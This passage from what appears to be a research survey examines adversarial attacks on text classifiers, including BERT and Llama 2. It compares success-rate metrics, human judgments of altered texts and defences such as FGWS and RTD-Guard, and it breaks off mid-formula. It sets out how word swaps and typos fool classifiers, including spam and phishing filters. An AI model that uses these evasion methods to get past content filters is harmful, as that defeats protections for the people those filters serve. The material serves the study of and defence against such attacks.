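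An accuracy of 10.6% under attack converts to a success rate of 88.7% if the original accuracy was 94.2% and 88.9% if it was 95.1%, so the choice of original accuracy hardly affects the conversion. The comparison between attacks is less reliable, because Liu, Yu and colleagues present CWBA, GBDA and DeepWordBug alongside three attacks whose results apparently come from other classifiers and other samples. They also give edit distances for those three attacks, which neither earlier paper reports. Unless someone had kept the altered texts from the earlier experiments, these distances must come from a different set, so the accuracy and edit distance in a single row may describe two different runs.

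### Success as a share of what?

Reported success rates can also differ because papers divide by different totals. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides the number of successful attacks by the number of all test texts, not just those the classifier originally got right. Under that definition, an attack's success rate cannot exceed the classifier's original accuracy, so a less accurate classifier looks more robust.

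In one test in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), TextFooler reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 78.0% to 26.0%. This is a success rate of 66.7% by the usual definition, which the paper uses, but the rate would be 52.0% as a share of all test texts.

A success rate reflects the attack as much as the classifier. In the same test, A2T succeeded against the BERT classifier on only 25.4% of texts, so anyone who had run only A2T could have concluded that the classifier was fairly robust.

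### Averages that leave out the hard texts

Papers usually average edit distance and similarity over successful attacks only. This flatters an attack that succeeds only on easy texts.

Suppose that one attack fools a classifier on two texts out of ten, with one edit each. A second attack also needs one edit for each of those two texts, and fools the classifier on the other eight with four edits each. The second attack does at least as well on every text, but its average is 3.4 edits and the first attack's is 1. (These numbers are illustrative.)

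On QNLI, the search by Pruthi and colleagues averaged 1.6 edits and Charmer averaged 1.9, but the former succeeded on only 17.7% of the texts and Charmer on 97.7%. Charmer's average is probably higher because it includes many texts on which the other search failed. BAE's similarity of 0.97 on AG News, the highest in the comparison, likewise covers only the 17.1% of texts on which it succeeded.

One remedy is to compare two attacks only on texts where both succeed. Another is to count how many texts each attack succeeds on within a fixed number of edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did this for Charmer on SST-2, where a single edit fooled an ordinary BERT classifier on 64.0% of the texts. Similar counts for all the attacks would rank them better than average edit distances do.

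### How typos affect the automatic scores

A low similarity score can mean either that an edit changed the meaning or that the sentence encoder failed to recognise a misspelt word. The encoder is a neural network trained on ordinary text, so it may have the same trouble with typos as the classifier under attack.

The results on AG News suggest that similarity scores can understate how much of a text's meaning survives misspelling. DeepWordBug made 11.8 character edits on average, and its texts had a similarity of 0.78 to the originals. TextFooler made 53.2 character edits, replacing about nine words with supposed synonyms, yet its texts scored 0.84. DeepWordBug left most of the letters in place, and people can often work out a misspelt word. CWBA had the lowest similarity on both datasets, and its average of 0.53 on SST-2 would normally indicate a very different sentence.

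The alternative explanation is that these typos made the texts unreadable. The similarity score doesn't show which explanation is correct, so a similarity limit may reject harmless typos while accepting a synonym that changes the meaning. Charmer avoids most of the penalty because it makes few edits.

Perplexity has a similar problem. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured it with GPT-2 for three short sentences:

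| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 137 |
| This film is bad | 237 |
| This film is goodd | 1,045 |

The typo keeps the meaning but raises perplexity far more than the change that reverses the meaning. They therefore advise against using perplexity to judge whether an attack is imperceptible. Perplexity still partly reflects how much of a text looks odd. On AG News, Charmer's texts had an average perplexity of 161, compared with 334 for TextFooler, because a few typos have little effect on a long item. On the much shorter SST-2 sentences, the averages were 569 for Charmer and 539 for TextFooler.

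An attack's success rate can include edits that change the correct answer. In one MNLI example, the classifier has to decide whether "The new rights are nice enough" implies "Everyone really likes the newest benefits", and the correct label is neutral. BERT-Attack and TextGrad both replaced "likes" with "hates", while TextFooler replaced "everyone" with "nobody". The classifier changed its answer each time, so all three edits counted as successes. But "contradiction" is a reasonable answer after these edits, so it isn't clear that the classifier made a mistake.

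### Does the order hold in other languages?

BAE succeeded more often than TextFooler on Bangla text. In 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested both attacks on five transformer models and four sentiment datasets. The average success rate was 54.2% for BAE and 32.1% for TextFooler. BAE had the higher rate on every model, with the smallest gap on MuRIL, a model trained on Indian languages (40.2% to 20.6%).

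These rates aren't directly comparable with the English ones because all five models had already been trained against adversarial examples. The reversed order is still informative, and the settings may again explain it. Ahmed and colleagues required a similarity of only 0.7, measured with LaBSE, an encoder that works better than earlier ones on languages other than English. If that limit applied to BAE, it could alter the text far more than under TextAttack's limit of 0.94.

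TextFooler may also have had poorer candidate replacement words, because it finds them using word vectors adjusted for synonyms, and Bangla has few of the dictionaries and other resources needed to make those vectors. A masked language model can be trained on ordinary text alone. Ahmed and colleagues trained and tested each model with a single random seed, so their results don't show how much the rates would vary between runs.

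### Language models as classifiers

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also ran Charmer-Fast and five of the earlier attacks on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They put instructions before and after each text and used the model's next-token probabilities as the class scores. The attacks could edit the text but not the instructions.

| Attack | SST-2: BERT | SST-2: Llama 2 | QNLI: BERT | QNLI: Llama 2 | RTE: BERT | RTE: Llama 2 |
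|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 81.4% | 50.8% | 71.6% | 49.9% | 65.7% | 51.0% |
| TextBugger | 68.5% | 41.9% | 75.8% | 58.9% | 74.1% | 79.6% |
| BAE | 66.4% | 60.1% | 40.0% | 47.2% | 64.7% | 66.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 69.6% | 57.9% | 70.2% | 60.3% | 68.0% | 90.8% |
| TextFooler | 95.2% | 85.8% | 80.6% | 64.0% | 79.6% | 86.4% |
| Charmer-Fast | 100% | 95.5% | 94.7% | 93.5% | 89.6% | 97.1% |

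Llama 2 was much more resistant than BERT to DeepWordBug, which chooses its typos at random, but hardly more resistant to Charmer-Fast, which searches for harmful typos and needed only 2.6 edits per SST-2 sentence. A larger model trained on more text may have learned to handle typical misspellings but still have trouble with a few unusual ones.

On RTE, every attack except DeepWordBug succeeded more often against Llama 2 than against BERT. This may be due more to prompting than to the model, since BERT had been fine-tuned for the task and Llama 2 was only given instructions. OASIS, the chain of label-only attacks, likewise succeeded less often on AG News against the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 than against the same model given only instructions.

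Attacks on newer language models mostly use other methods, so their results can't be added to this table. For example, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3 8B and two other language models on texts prepared by attacking smaller substitute models. The rates they reported don't show what a search with access to each model's scores could achieve.

*From Insight to Exploit* (2025) tests larger models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, on more practical tasks, including detecting spam, hate speech and fake news. The attacker is also a language model, which writes the altered text. In some tests the same model is both attacker and target, and in others GPT-4o attacks Llama 3. The paper rejected the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 as a target because its accuracy without fine-tuning was too uneven across the tasks. A weak classifier is a poor target because many of its correct answers may be close to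 guesses that almost any edit could overturn.

Language models sometimes refuse to answer, so the success rate of an attack also depends on how refusals are counted. *PivotAttack* (2026), which introduces a label-only attack and includes Qwen and Gemma models among its targets, leaves out texts that trigger a refusal. Suppose a model classifies 100 texts correctly before an attack, then mislabels 40, refuses to label 20 and gets 40 right. The success rate is 50% if refusals are excluded, 40% if they count as failed attacks, and 60% if they count as successes. For a filter that has to label every message, a refusal could be as bad as an error.

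The evidence is thin partly because small classifiers remain competitive. On 1,000 texts from the Assassin collection, *Q-FAKER* (2025) found that fine-tuned BERT was 98.4% accurate, compared with 98.1% for LLaMA 7B and 95.6% for Mistral 7B without fine-tuning. The paper focuses on smaller models because they are cheaper and faster for tasks such as filtering spam.

None of these comparisons includes a leading language model of 2026. Charmer and TextFooler would be difficult to run on a commercial model that returns only its answer, since both need the model's scores. The 95.5% success rate against Llama 2 shows that a model with billions of parameters can be almost as easy to fool as BERT, but it isn't an estimate for current models, which may handle typos far better.

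## Do people notice the changes, and does the meaning survive?

Researchers can't tell from success rates and similarity scores whether an altered text is valid (it keeps its label or meaning) or natural (it seems human-written), so they have to ask people. Some studies test validity, some test naturalness, and a few test both.

### Passing one test and failing the other

An edit can change the meaning without being noticeable, or the reverse. Morris and colleagues illustrate this with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" leaves a natural line with a different meaning. Opening with "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning, but a reader would suspect tampering, because Shakespeare never used "gonna".

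Real attacks produce both changes in meaning and unnatural wording. Jin and colleagues give an example in which "a kid with red hat is running" implies "a kid is running". Changing the second sentence to "a girl is running" sounds natural, but the implication no longer holds because the kid may be a boy, so a classifier that changes its answer to "neutral" is right. In the film reviews that Morris and colleagues examined, TextFooler had changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which is still praise, though hardly anyone would write it. It had also changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike", which is unnatural and means something different.

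An attack can also change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. For example, a long review can lose the meaning of one sentence and still be clearly negative. Occasionally, an attack keeps the meaning but changes the correct label, as when "wherefore" replaces "why" in a text that a classifier has to identify as Modern or Early Modern English. Much of the disagreement between human studies comes from whether they measured changes in the label or in the meaning.

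### What the attacks' developers found

To evaluate TextFooler, Jin and colleagues had two judges per task assess 100 film reviews from MR and 100 sentence pairs from SNLI. The judges gave the original and altered versions the same label for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the pairs. Average grammar ratings fell only from 4.22 to 4.01 out of 5 on MR and from 4.50 to 4.27 on SNLI. The altered reviews came from an attack on a recurrent network, so only the SNLI results are about BERT.

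Li and colleagues had three people label 100 original and 100 altered texts from each dataset, and used the majority label. Liu and colleagues tested CWBA, their character-level attack, also with three people and 100 sentences per dataset.

| Attack | Collection | People's accuracy: original texts | People's accuracy: altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | IMDB | 91% | 85% |
| BERT-Attack | MNLI | 90% | 70% |
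| CWBA | AG News | 90.3% | 80.8% |
| CWBA | Yelp | 91.2% | 82.2% |

With 100 texts in each group, the six-point fall on IMDB could easily be chance, since its standard error is about 4.6 points. The 20-point fall on MNLI is much too large for that. The BERT-Attack paper nevertheless says that the edits in its examples from both collections do not mislead human judges. Li and colleagues explain the MNLI result by saying that the two sentences of a pair share many words, so changing those words makes the pair harder to judge. But some edits may have changed the right answer, as "girl" does.

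The CWBA evaluators also had to find and correct the misspelt words. On AG News they found 93.4% and corrected 82.4%, and the Yelp figures are nearly the same. Their classification accuracy still fell by nine or ten points, probably because there were so many typos. CWBA made an average of 17 character edits per news item. On two tasks that involve labelling individual words, it made about two edits per labelled item, and people's scores fell by only three to four points.

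### Nine word attacks and 378 readers

When only two or three people judge each attack, one lenient judge can change the result considerably. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) therefore ran a much larger survey in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asking the same questions about nine word attacks. They attacked DistilBERT sentiment classifiers on IMDB, MR and Yelp, and 378 adults judged more than 3,000 original and altered texts of up to 50 words. The researchers recruited 178 of the adults through channels such as LinkedIn and university networks, and the other 200 through Prolific, a paid survey platform, where participants had to pass two attention checks.

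The questionnaire had three parts:

1. Participants saw five altered and five unaltered texts in random order, never two versions of the same text. They chose a sentiment for each, rated how clear it was, and said whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. If they suspected a computer, they marked the words they thought it had changed.
2. They saw four more altered texts, learned how many words the attack had changed in each, and had to pick that many.
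3. They saw the same four texts beside the originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the meaning had survived.

The table shows the results by attack. FGA is a faster version of Alzantot's genetic attack, IGA is another evolutionary attack, and PSO is the particle swarm attack by Zang and colleagues. Kuleshov's attack uses greedy search, as do TextFooler and PWWS.

| Attack | Correct sentiment | Suspected of computer changes | Changed words found, number known | Meaning kept (1–4) |
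|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 45.3% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 39.4% | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 54.7% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 44.3% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 63.7% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 46.3% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 54.7% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 65.9% | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 57.8% | 2.58 |
| All altered texts | 71.9% | 60.3% | 52.4% | 2.11 |
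| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | – | – |

Participants suspected 60.3% of the altered texts but also 21.4% of the unaltered ones. If half of the texts are altered, they are right about 69% of the time. Morris and colleagues got almost the same result in 2020, when crowd workers judged film reviews that TextFooler had altered. The workers suspected 57.0% of the altered reviews and 18.6% of the originals, for an accuracy of 69.2%. The two studies used different readers and texts, and in both, people noticed many word swaps but also missed many.

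In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people's labels differed from the original for 28.1% of the altered texts and 11.2% of the unaltered ones, so the edits account for about 17 percentage points. The paper emphasises the 28.1%, which overstates the effect of the attacks.

An attack that does well on naturalness can do badly on validity, and vice versa. BAE and CLARE both take their words from a masked language model, and readers suspected their texts less often than those of any other attack except FGA. But readers identified the sentiment of these texts correctly only 55.4% of the time, little better than guessing. Choosing a word that fits the sentence helps to hide the swap but does little to preserve the sentiment. For TextFooler, IGA and Kuleshov's attack, readers' accuracy on sentiment was within three percentage points of their accuracy on the unaltered texts, yet they suspected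 about 60% of the altered texts. BERT-Attack also uses a masked language model but did poorly on both measures, so the source of the words isn't the only factor.

FGA did well on both, but it had an advantage because readers were more suspicious of texts with more changes, and FGA, like IGA, can't change more than 20% of the words. Dyrmishi and colleagues chose texts evenly across levels of change, up to 40% of the words, so 60.3% isn't the suspicion rate for what these attacks normally produce. On long reviews, where BERT-Attack changes about 4% of the words, readers might well notice less.

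The share of words changed had no measurable effect on whether people chose the right sentiment, probably because one badly chosen word can reverse the sentiment of a short review, while several good synonyms leave it unchanged.

### What gives a swap away?

Unclear meaning makes readers suspicious. Participants in the 2023 survey rated the clarity of altered texts at 2.60 out of 4 on average, compared with 3.44 for unaltered ones. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they found "not clear", but 25.5% of those they found "very clear". They also suspected 21.4% of unaltered texts, so a swap that leaves a clear sentence seems to raise little extra suspicion.

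Dyrmishi and colleagues may have misread their data on grammatical errors. They conclude that errors don't make readers more suspicious, because readers suspected 73.0% of the altered texts without errors but only 44.6% of those with errors, a result they find surprising. However, the questionnaire asked whether the text respects grammar rules, so "yes" meant that it had no errors, and they appear to have counted "yes" as reporting an error. If so, the two figures are swapped, and readers were more suspicious of ungrammatical texts.

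Other results in the paper support this reading. CLARE has the most errors of the nine attacks when readers see its texts alone (53.8%) but the fewest new errors when they also see the originals (16.4%). BERT-Attack shows the reverse pattern, with 23.7% for the texts alone and 55.4% with the originals. The two sets of figures are consistent if the first set actually gives the shares of grammatical texts. Such a mix-up would also explain why the paper reports that readers found fewer errors in more heavily altered texts, while an automatic grammar checker found more.

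### When the label survives but the meaning doesn't

TextFooler's texts seem valid when judged only by their labels, since readers in the 2023 survey chose the right sentiment for 85.9% of them. But their score for keeping the meaning was only 2.47 out of 4 in the same survey.

People's ratings depend on how the question is worded. Jin and colleagues asked whether the original and altered texts were similar and got an average of 0.91 on MR, where 1 means similar and 0 dissimilar. Morris and colleagues argue that people call two texts similar when they share most of their words, even if they mean different things, so they asked ten crowd workers per text whether the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those from Alzantot's genetic attack 2.70, on a scale where 3 is "not sure" and 4 is "agree".

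Hauser and colleagues asked workers whether individual word swaps preserve meaning, using 100 word pairs for each attack and another 100 swaps shown with the surrounding words. In a trial run, many workers agreed that even replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning. The researchers then added a note explaining that fitting the same context isn't enough. The table shows the share of swaps with an average rating above 5 on a seven-point scale, where 5 means "somewhat agree".

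| Attack | Word pair alone | With surrounding words |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 22% | 24% |
| PWWS | 21% | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 4% | 7% |
| BAE | 0% | 3% |

PWWS does worse in context, where a synonym for the wrong sense of a word stands out.

Most attacks need several swaps, so far fewer whole texts keep their meaning. If q is the share of good swaps and p(i) the share of successful attacks with i swaps, Hauser and colleagues estimate the share of valid attacks as

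Σ_i p(i) · qⁱ.

With TextFooler's q of 0.24, a text with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, but a text with three has a 1.4% chance. Averaged over the number of swaps each attack actually makes, the estimated chance is around 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE.

The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent, which Hauser and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. They think the estimate is still optimistic, partly because readers may accept each of several changes separately but reject them together. But it could also be much too low. If all texts had the same number of swaps, and either every swap in a text kept the meaning or none did, 24% of TextFooler's successes would be valid, not 4%. The ratings for individual swaps are therefore more reliable than the estimate for whole texts. Neither measures how often a text's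 correct label stays the same, which matters more for a sentiment classifier.

### Stricter limits leave few successes

Morris and colleagues used their ratings to build a stricter version of TextFooler. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between the old and new word from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of at least 0.98 between the sentences (measured with a BERT-based encoder), and rejected any swap that a grammar checker flagged. The target was BERT in every test.

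| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler: success rate | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Stricter version: success rate | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| TextFooler: meaning kept (1–5) | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – | – |
| Stricter version: meaning kept (1–5) | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – | – |

Readers also found it harder to tell the stricter version's texts from real reviews. Their accuracy on MR fell from 69.2% to 58.8% (guessing would give 50%).

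The minimum similarity between words lowers the success rate more than the other limits do. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the other limits, the success rate rose back to between 52.9% and 87.1%, depending on the collection. Removing the grammar check raised the rate by less than two percentage points. A better search didn't help much either. Under the strict limits, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 12.0% of MR reviews, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's search, and needed about 160 times as many queries.

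The limits may also reject many good synonyms, so results under them may overstate BERT's robustness to synonyms. Hauser and colleagues point out that people accepted some swaps with much lower similarity. They also tested milder limits, with a minimum similarity of 0.7 for words and 0.9 for sentences, and always compared the new text with the original. Under these limits, TextFooler succeeded on 11.6% of AG News items and 25.2% of Yelp reviews, compared with 85.0% and 90.5% in its standard form. The success rate therefore depends on the limits, but even moderate ones lower it considerably.

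Some adversarial examples do pass both tests. Morris and colleagues' stricter attack changed BERT's label for one review by replacing "Skip the film" with "Skip the films". They also list ten randomly chosen reviews. The attack succeeded on only one of these, by changing "clever bits" to "clever traits", and BERT had been only 60.8% confident in its original label for that review. The attack may mostly work on reviews that the classifier nearly got wrong, although one case is hardly enough to tell.

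### Can people write better adversarial examples?

For *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues asked 43 crowd workers to fool a RoBERTa sentiment classifier. The workers could only replace single words in IMDB reviews, and had to keep the meaning and grammar intact. A web page highlighted the words by saliency and showed the classifier's new prediction after each round of changes. Workers had to submit at least 15 rounds before moving to the next review. The researchers then ran four automatic attacks on the same 170 reviews, and a separate group of people rated the sentiment of the results.

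| Source of the changes | Success rate | Successes that kept the sentiment | Successful and kept the sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
| Particle swarm | 100% | 82% | 82% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |

The last column multiplies the two before it. By this measure, human workers did worse than every automatic attack, although they needed only 10.9 queries on average. 90% of their failed attempts kept the review's sentiment. This means many of their successes came from actually making a review more positive or negative. When they weren't instructed to preserve meaning and grammar, they had succeeded on 86% of reviews.

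Mozes and colleagues found no significant difference in naturalness between texts altered by people and texts altered by automatic attacks in most comparisons, though people introduced fewer grammatical errors than most of the attacks did. Word swaps seem to read oddly even when a person chooses them, perhaps because replacing single words limits how a sentence can be rewritten.

BAE's texts kept their sentiment 82% of the time here, whereas readers in the 2023 survey got only 55.4% right. Text length could explain much of this difference. The survey used texts of at most 50 words, with up to 40% of the words changed, while IMDB reviews average over 200 words and usually express the same opinion several times.

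### Judging some of BERT-Attack's examples

Three of the examples that Li and colleagues published show how hard it can be to decide whether a success is real.

One MNLI pair, labelled "contradiction", consists of "Some rooms have balconies" followed by "All of the rooms have balconies off of them." When BERT-Attack changed "some" to "many", the classifier's answer became "neutral". The new sentence reads naturally, but its meaning is different, since "many" is more than "some". The correct label probably stays the same, though. In strict logic, neither word rules out "all", so "neutral" would be correct both before and after the edit. In ordinary conversation, both words suggest "not all", so "contradiction" would be correct both times. This is still a poor example of a classifier's mistake, because the new answer is correct on the strict reading.

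In a film review, the attack replaced "highly" with "inordinately" in "i highly recommend it", and the classifier's label changed from positive to negative. "Inordinately" means "excessively", so the new phrase is odd and its sense is slightly different. But the reviewer also says they could watch the movie "over and over again", and no reader would take the review as negative. This is a valid adversarial example, though a careful reader would probably pause at the word.

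A third example passes both tests. In a negative review of a BBC adaptation, BERT-Attack replaced "story" with "plot" in the phrase "to make the story more 'horrible?'", which changed the classifier's prediction to positive. The two words are near-synonyms here, and either would be ordinary in a review.

### Do swaps hide better, and do typos do less harm?

People often say that word swaps are harder to notice but may change the meaning, whereas typos are obvious but leave it intact. The evidence supports the claim about noticing fairly well. Readers who knew how many words an attack had swapped found 52.4% of them, while CWBA's evaluators, who also knew that the texts were altered, found more than 92% of the misspelt words in news items and reviews. Word swaps can still give an attack away, because noticing a single odd word is enough to make a reader suspicious of the whole text.

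Both word and character edits range from nearly harmless to damaging, and the choice of attack matters at least as much as which kind of edit it makes. CWBA's typos reduced people's accuracy by nine or ten percentage points. TextFooler's word swaps reduced it by about three points in the 2023 survey, which wasn't a statistically significant difference from unaltered texts, but BAE and CLARE, which also edit words, reduced it by 33 points. Charmer needs far fewer character edits than CWBA, so its typos probably interfere much less with reading.

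These comparisons are rough because the studies used different readers, texts and questions. None of the studies described here showed the same readers both word swaps and typos in the same texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues left out character attacks, arguing that people detect them easily and that spelling and grammar checkers can reverse them. The largest earlier study they list had 297 participants, but it covered only TextBugger, which mixes typos with word swaps.

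Readers can notice a typo without suspecting an attack, since people often misspell words. Morris and colleagues allow that a text with only a few misspellings may not look suspicious. The CWBA evaluators had to find the altered words but didn't have to judge whether a person could have written the text, so their results don't show whether the typos seemed unnatural or were just noticeable.

How much it matters that people notice the changes or that the meaning survives depends on the attacker's purpose. A phishing email has to get past the filter and then convince its reader, so odd wording can make it fail even if the filter misses it. Morris and colleagues note that people who read pirated documents don't care about changes as long as the content survives. A developer looking for a classifier's mistakes can use unnatural text, as long as the changes don't alter its correct label.

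## Why do the classifiers fail, and what do defences show about the causes?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why small edits mislead accurate classifiers. A classifier may rely on a few cue words, or the replacement words may have been too rare in its training data. A typo may cause the tokenizer to split a familiar word into unfamiliar subwords. The geometry of the vector space may place most texts near a boundary between classes. Finally, some apparent failures may be correct answers, because the edit changed the text's true label.

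More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Defences help distinguish them because each defence usually targets one suspected cause and leaves the others unchanged.

### Are the replacement words too rare?

In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) counted how often replaced words and their substitutes occur in the training text. They attacked RoBERTa sentiment classifiers with PWWS, Alzantot's genetic attack and two simple baselines that replace randomly chosen words with WordNet synonyms. The "random" baseline picks the synonym at random, while the "prioritised" one uses the synonym that changes the classifier's confidence most.

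The table shows the IMDB results. The counts are geometric means, calculated from the paper's average logarithms, and include only substitutes that occur in the training reviews.

| Attack | Occurrences of replaced word | Occurrences of substitute | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 93.4% |
| Random | 2,000 | 80 | 87.3% |
| Prioritised | 2,000 | 80 | 41.5% |
| Genetic | 670 | 55 | 47.7% |
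| PWWS | 990 | 150 | 41.0% |

All four attacks replace common words with much rarer ones, but rarity alone does little to lower accuracy. The two baselines use equally rare substitutes, yet the random one lowers accuracy by about six percentage points and the prioritised one by more than fifty. The prioritised attack is more effective because it checks which synonym misleads the classifier it is attacking.

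Rarity could still make a word more likely to mislead. Mozes and colleagues used rarity to build a detector called FGWS, which replaces each rare word with its most frequent near-synonym and flags the text if the classifier's confidence then drops sharply. In one example, PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", which switched RoBERTa's label from positive to negative. FGWS put "smart" and "sweet" back, and the label returned to positive with 99.9% confidence.

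On IMDB, these replacements raised accuracy under PWWS from 41.0% to 75.4%. The detector caught 76.4% of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged 9.3% of unaltered reviews. It did less well against the genetic attack on SST-2, where it caught 57.0% of the successful attacks and accuracy rose from 40.8% to 61.7%.

These recoveries don't prove that rarity caused the errors. The most frequent synonym of a rare substitute is often the original word, so FGWS may work simply by undoing the attack. In a more direct test, Mozes and colleagues allowed only substitutes as frequent as the original word. The attacks became much weaker, but the restriction also left fewer candidate substitutes, which could explain the drop by itself.

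### Do a few words decide the label?

An attack can exploit cue words by removing one that supports the right label or adding one that the classifier associates with a wrong label. The celebrity surname that made Chinese BERT classify a text about a robbery as entertainment was an added cue. A detector from March 2026 provides further evidence that added words cause much of the misclassification.

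Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use ELECTRA, a language model from 2020 with an unusual kind of training. A small generator replaces some of the words in a text with plausible alternatives, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to judge whether each word is original. Word attacks also replace words, so the discriminator may recognise their edits without any training on attacks. RTD-Guard uses it in four steps:

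1. The discriminator gives each token a probability that something replaced it.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
3. The classifier labels both the text it received and the masked version.
4. RTD-Guard squares the change in confidence for the label of the received text, and flags the text if the result exceeds 0.09, which corresponds to a change of 30 percentage points.

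One of the paper's examples is a news item about an email scam, which BERT assigned to science and technology with 97% confidence. An attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and BERT then labelled the item world news with 54% confidence. After RTD-Guard masked the suspicious tokens, BERT returned to science and technology with 96% confidence. Its confidence in world news therefore fell to 4% at most, which gives a score of at least 0.25.

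The masked text also lacked "fraud squad chief", so BERT could identify the right topic without those words. The replacements caused the error, perhaps because "battalion" often occurs in reports about wars. Another item shows the same pattern, with "Clockwork" replacing the name "Victoria" and "enact" replacing "adopts". These are selected examples, and most attacks stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the text close to the decision boundary. Removing almost any word that favours the wrong label might then restore the right one.

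The table shows how well three detectors recognised attacks on a BERT classifier for AG News. The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen altered text a higher score than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so guessing would give 50%. The last column is for Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler.

| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | Stricter TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
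| GPT-2 perplexity | 88.6% | 86.9% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| FGWS | 84.2% | 91.0% | 71.6% | 72.9% |
| RTD-Guard | 98.4% | 98.3% | 97.8% | 97.5% |

FGWS detects PWWS much better than BAE, which takes its substitutes from a masked language model and so tends to use more common words. BAE still produces texts that BERT misclassifies, so an attack doesn't need rare words. RTD-Guard detects both attacks, which suggests that words that don't fit their context are a more general sign of an attack than rare words.

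Classifiers also rely on cue words in unaltered texts, often for good reason. Zhu and colleagues compared RTD-Guard with GradMask, a detector that uses the classifier's gradients to choose which words to mask. As GradMask masked more words, it increasingly removed those that carry the sentiment of ordinary reviews, and it raised many false alarms. A classifier has to rely on words such as "dreadful" to recognise a negative review, but it is vulnerable because it can give similar weight to words that have little to do with the right answer.

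### How useful is the detector?

Across three collections and four attacks, RTD-Guard's AUC ranged from 96.5% to 98.9%. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of ordinary texts, it caught 96.3% to 100% of the altered ones. But most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. If 10 texts in 1,000 were adversarial, the detector would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 99 of the 990 ordinary texts, so roughly nine alarms in ten would be wrong.

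The method needs two predictions from the classifier and one run of ELECTRA. It took 35.3 seconds on 2,444 news items, four times as long as running the classifier alone. WDR, a detector that deletes each word in turn, took 384.1 seconds.

Zhu and colleagues tested only word-level attacks, not typos, paraphrases of whole sentences, or attackers who know about the detector and look for texts that fool both it and the classifier. RTD-Guard also needs a discriminator trained on the language of the text, and a classifier that returns its confidence as well as its label.

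### Does the number of dimensions matter?

The geometry of high-dimensional spaces could make classifiers fragile. The outermost 1% of a ball's radius contains 3% of its volume in three dimensions, but 95% in 300 dimensions. If the vectors of texts were distributed similarly, most might lie near the edge of their class, where a small change could move them into another.

In *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024) consider this explanation but acknowledge that the geometry doesn't establish a cause. They trained ten recurrent networks on word vectors of 100 to 1,100 dimensions, attacked each with a method based on TextFooler, then tested every network on all the altered texts. They used DistilBERT only for comparison on unaltered text, so none of the attack results are for transformers.

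On IMDB, each network's accuracy was 22% to 33% on texts made to fool it, but 68% to 86% on texts made to fool the others. The gap was smaller on Twitter posts, where accuracy was 56% to 67% and 65% to 75% respectively. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that an attack works well only when the target has the same number of dimensions as the network the attack was designed for.

However, the experiment lacks an important control: a second, separately trained network with the same number of dimensions. Without one, it can't rule out that the altered texts transfer poorly to any other network. Even networks with 1,000 and 1,050 dimensions resisted each other's adversarial texts, and so small a difference seems unlikely to change the geometry much. The BERT-Attack tests in 2020 also found that transfer on IMDB is often poor when models differ in other ways.

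The results don't support the idea that extra dimensions make classifiers more fragile, since larger networks were not consistently easier to fool. On IMDB, the attack's success rate showed no clear trend as dimensions increased. On Twitter, it tended to fall, from about 28% at 100 dimensions to 18% at 1,100, calculated from the accuracies before and after the attack.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also propose a defence in which networks of different sizes vote on the label. Five networks kept 68% to 83% accuracy on the altered IMDB reviews, no better than a single network that the attack had not targeted. Each attack had also targeted only one network, but an attacker who expected a vote could target several, as SEP-Attack does.

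### Can a bound guarantee the label?

Another geometric explanation is that a classifier's scores change too steeply as a text's vectors change. Certified defences address this by trying to prove that no permitted edit can change the label.

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, published one for word substitutions in June 2026. It limits both the slope of the network's outputs and their curvature, which is how quickly the slope itself changes. Suppose that a substitution changes the numbers in the input vectors by δ_1, δ_2 and so on. The change in output F_i is then at most

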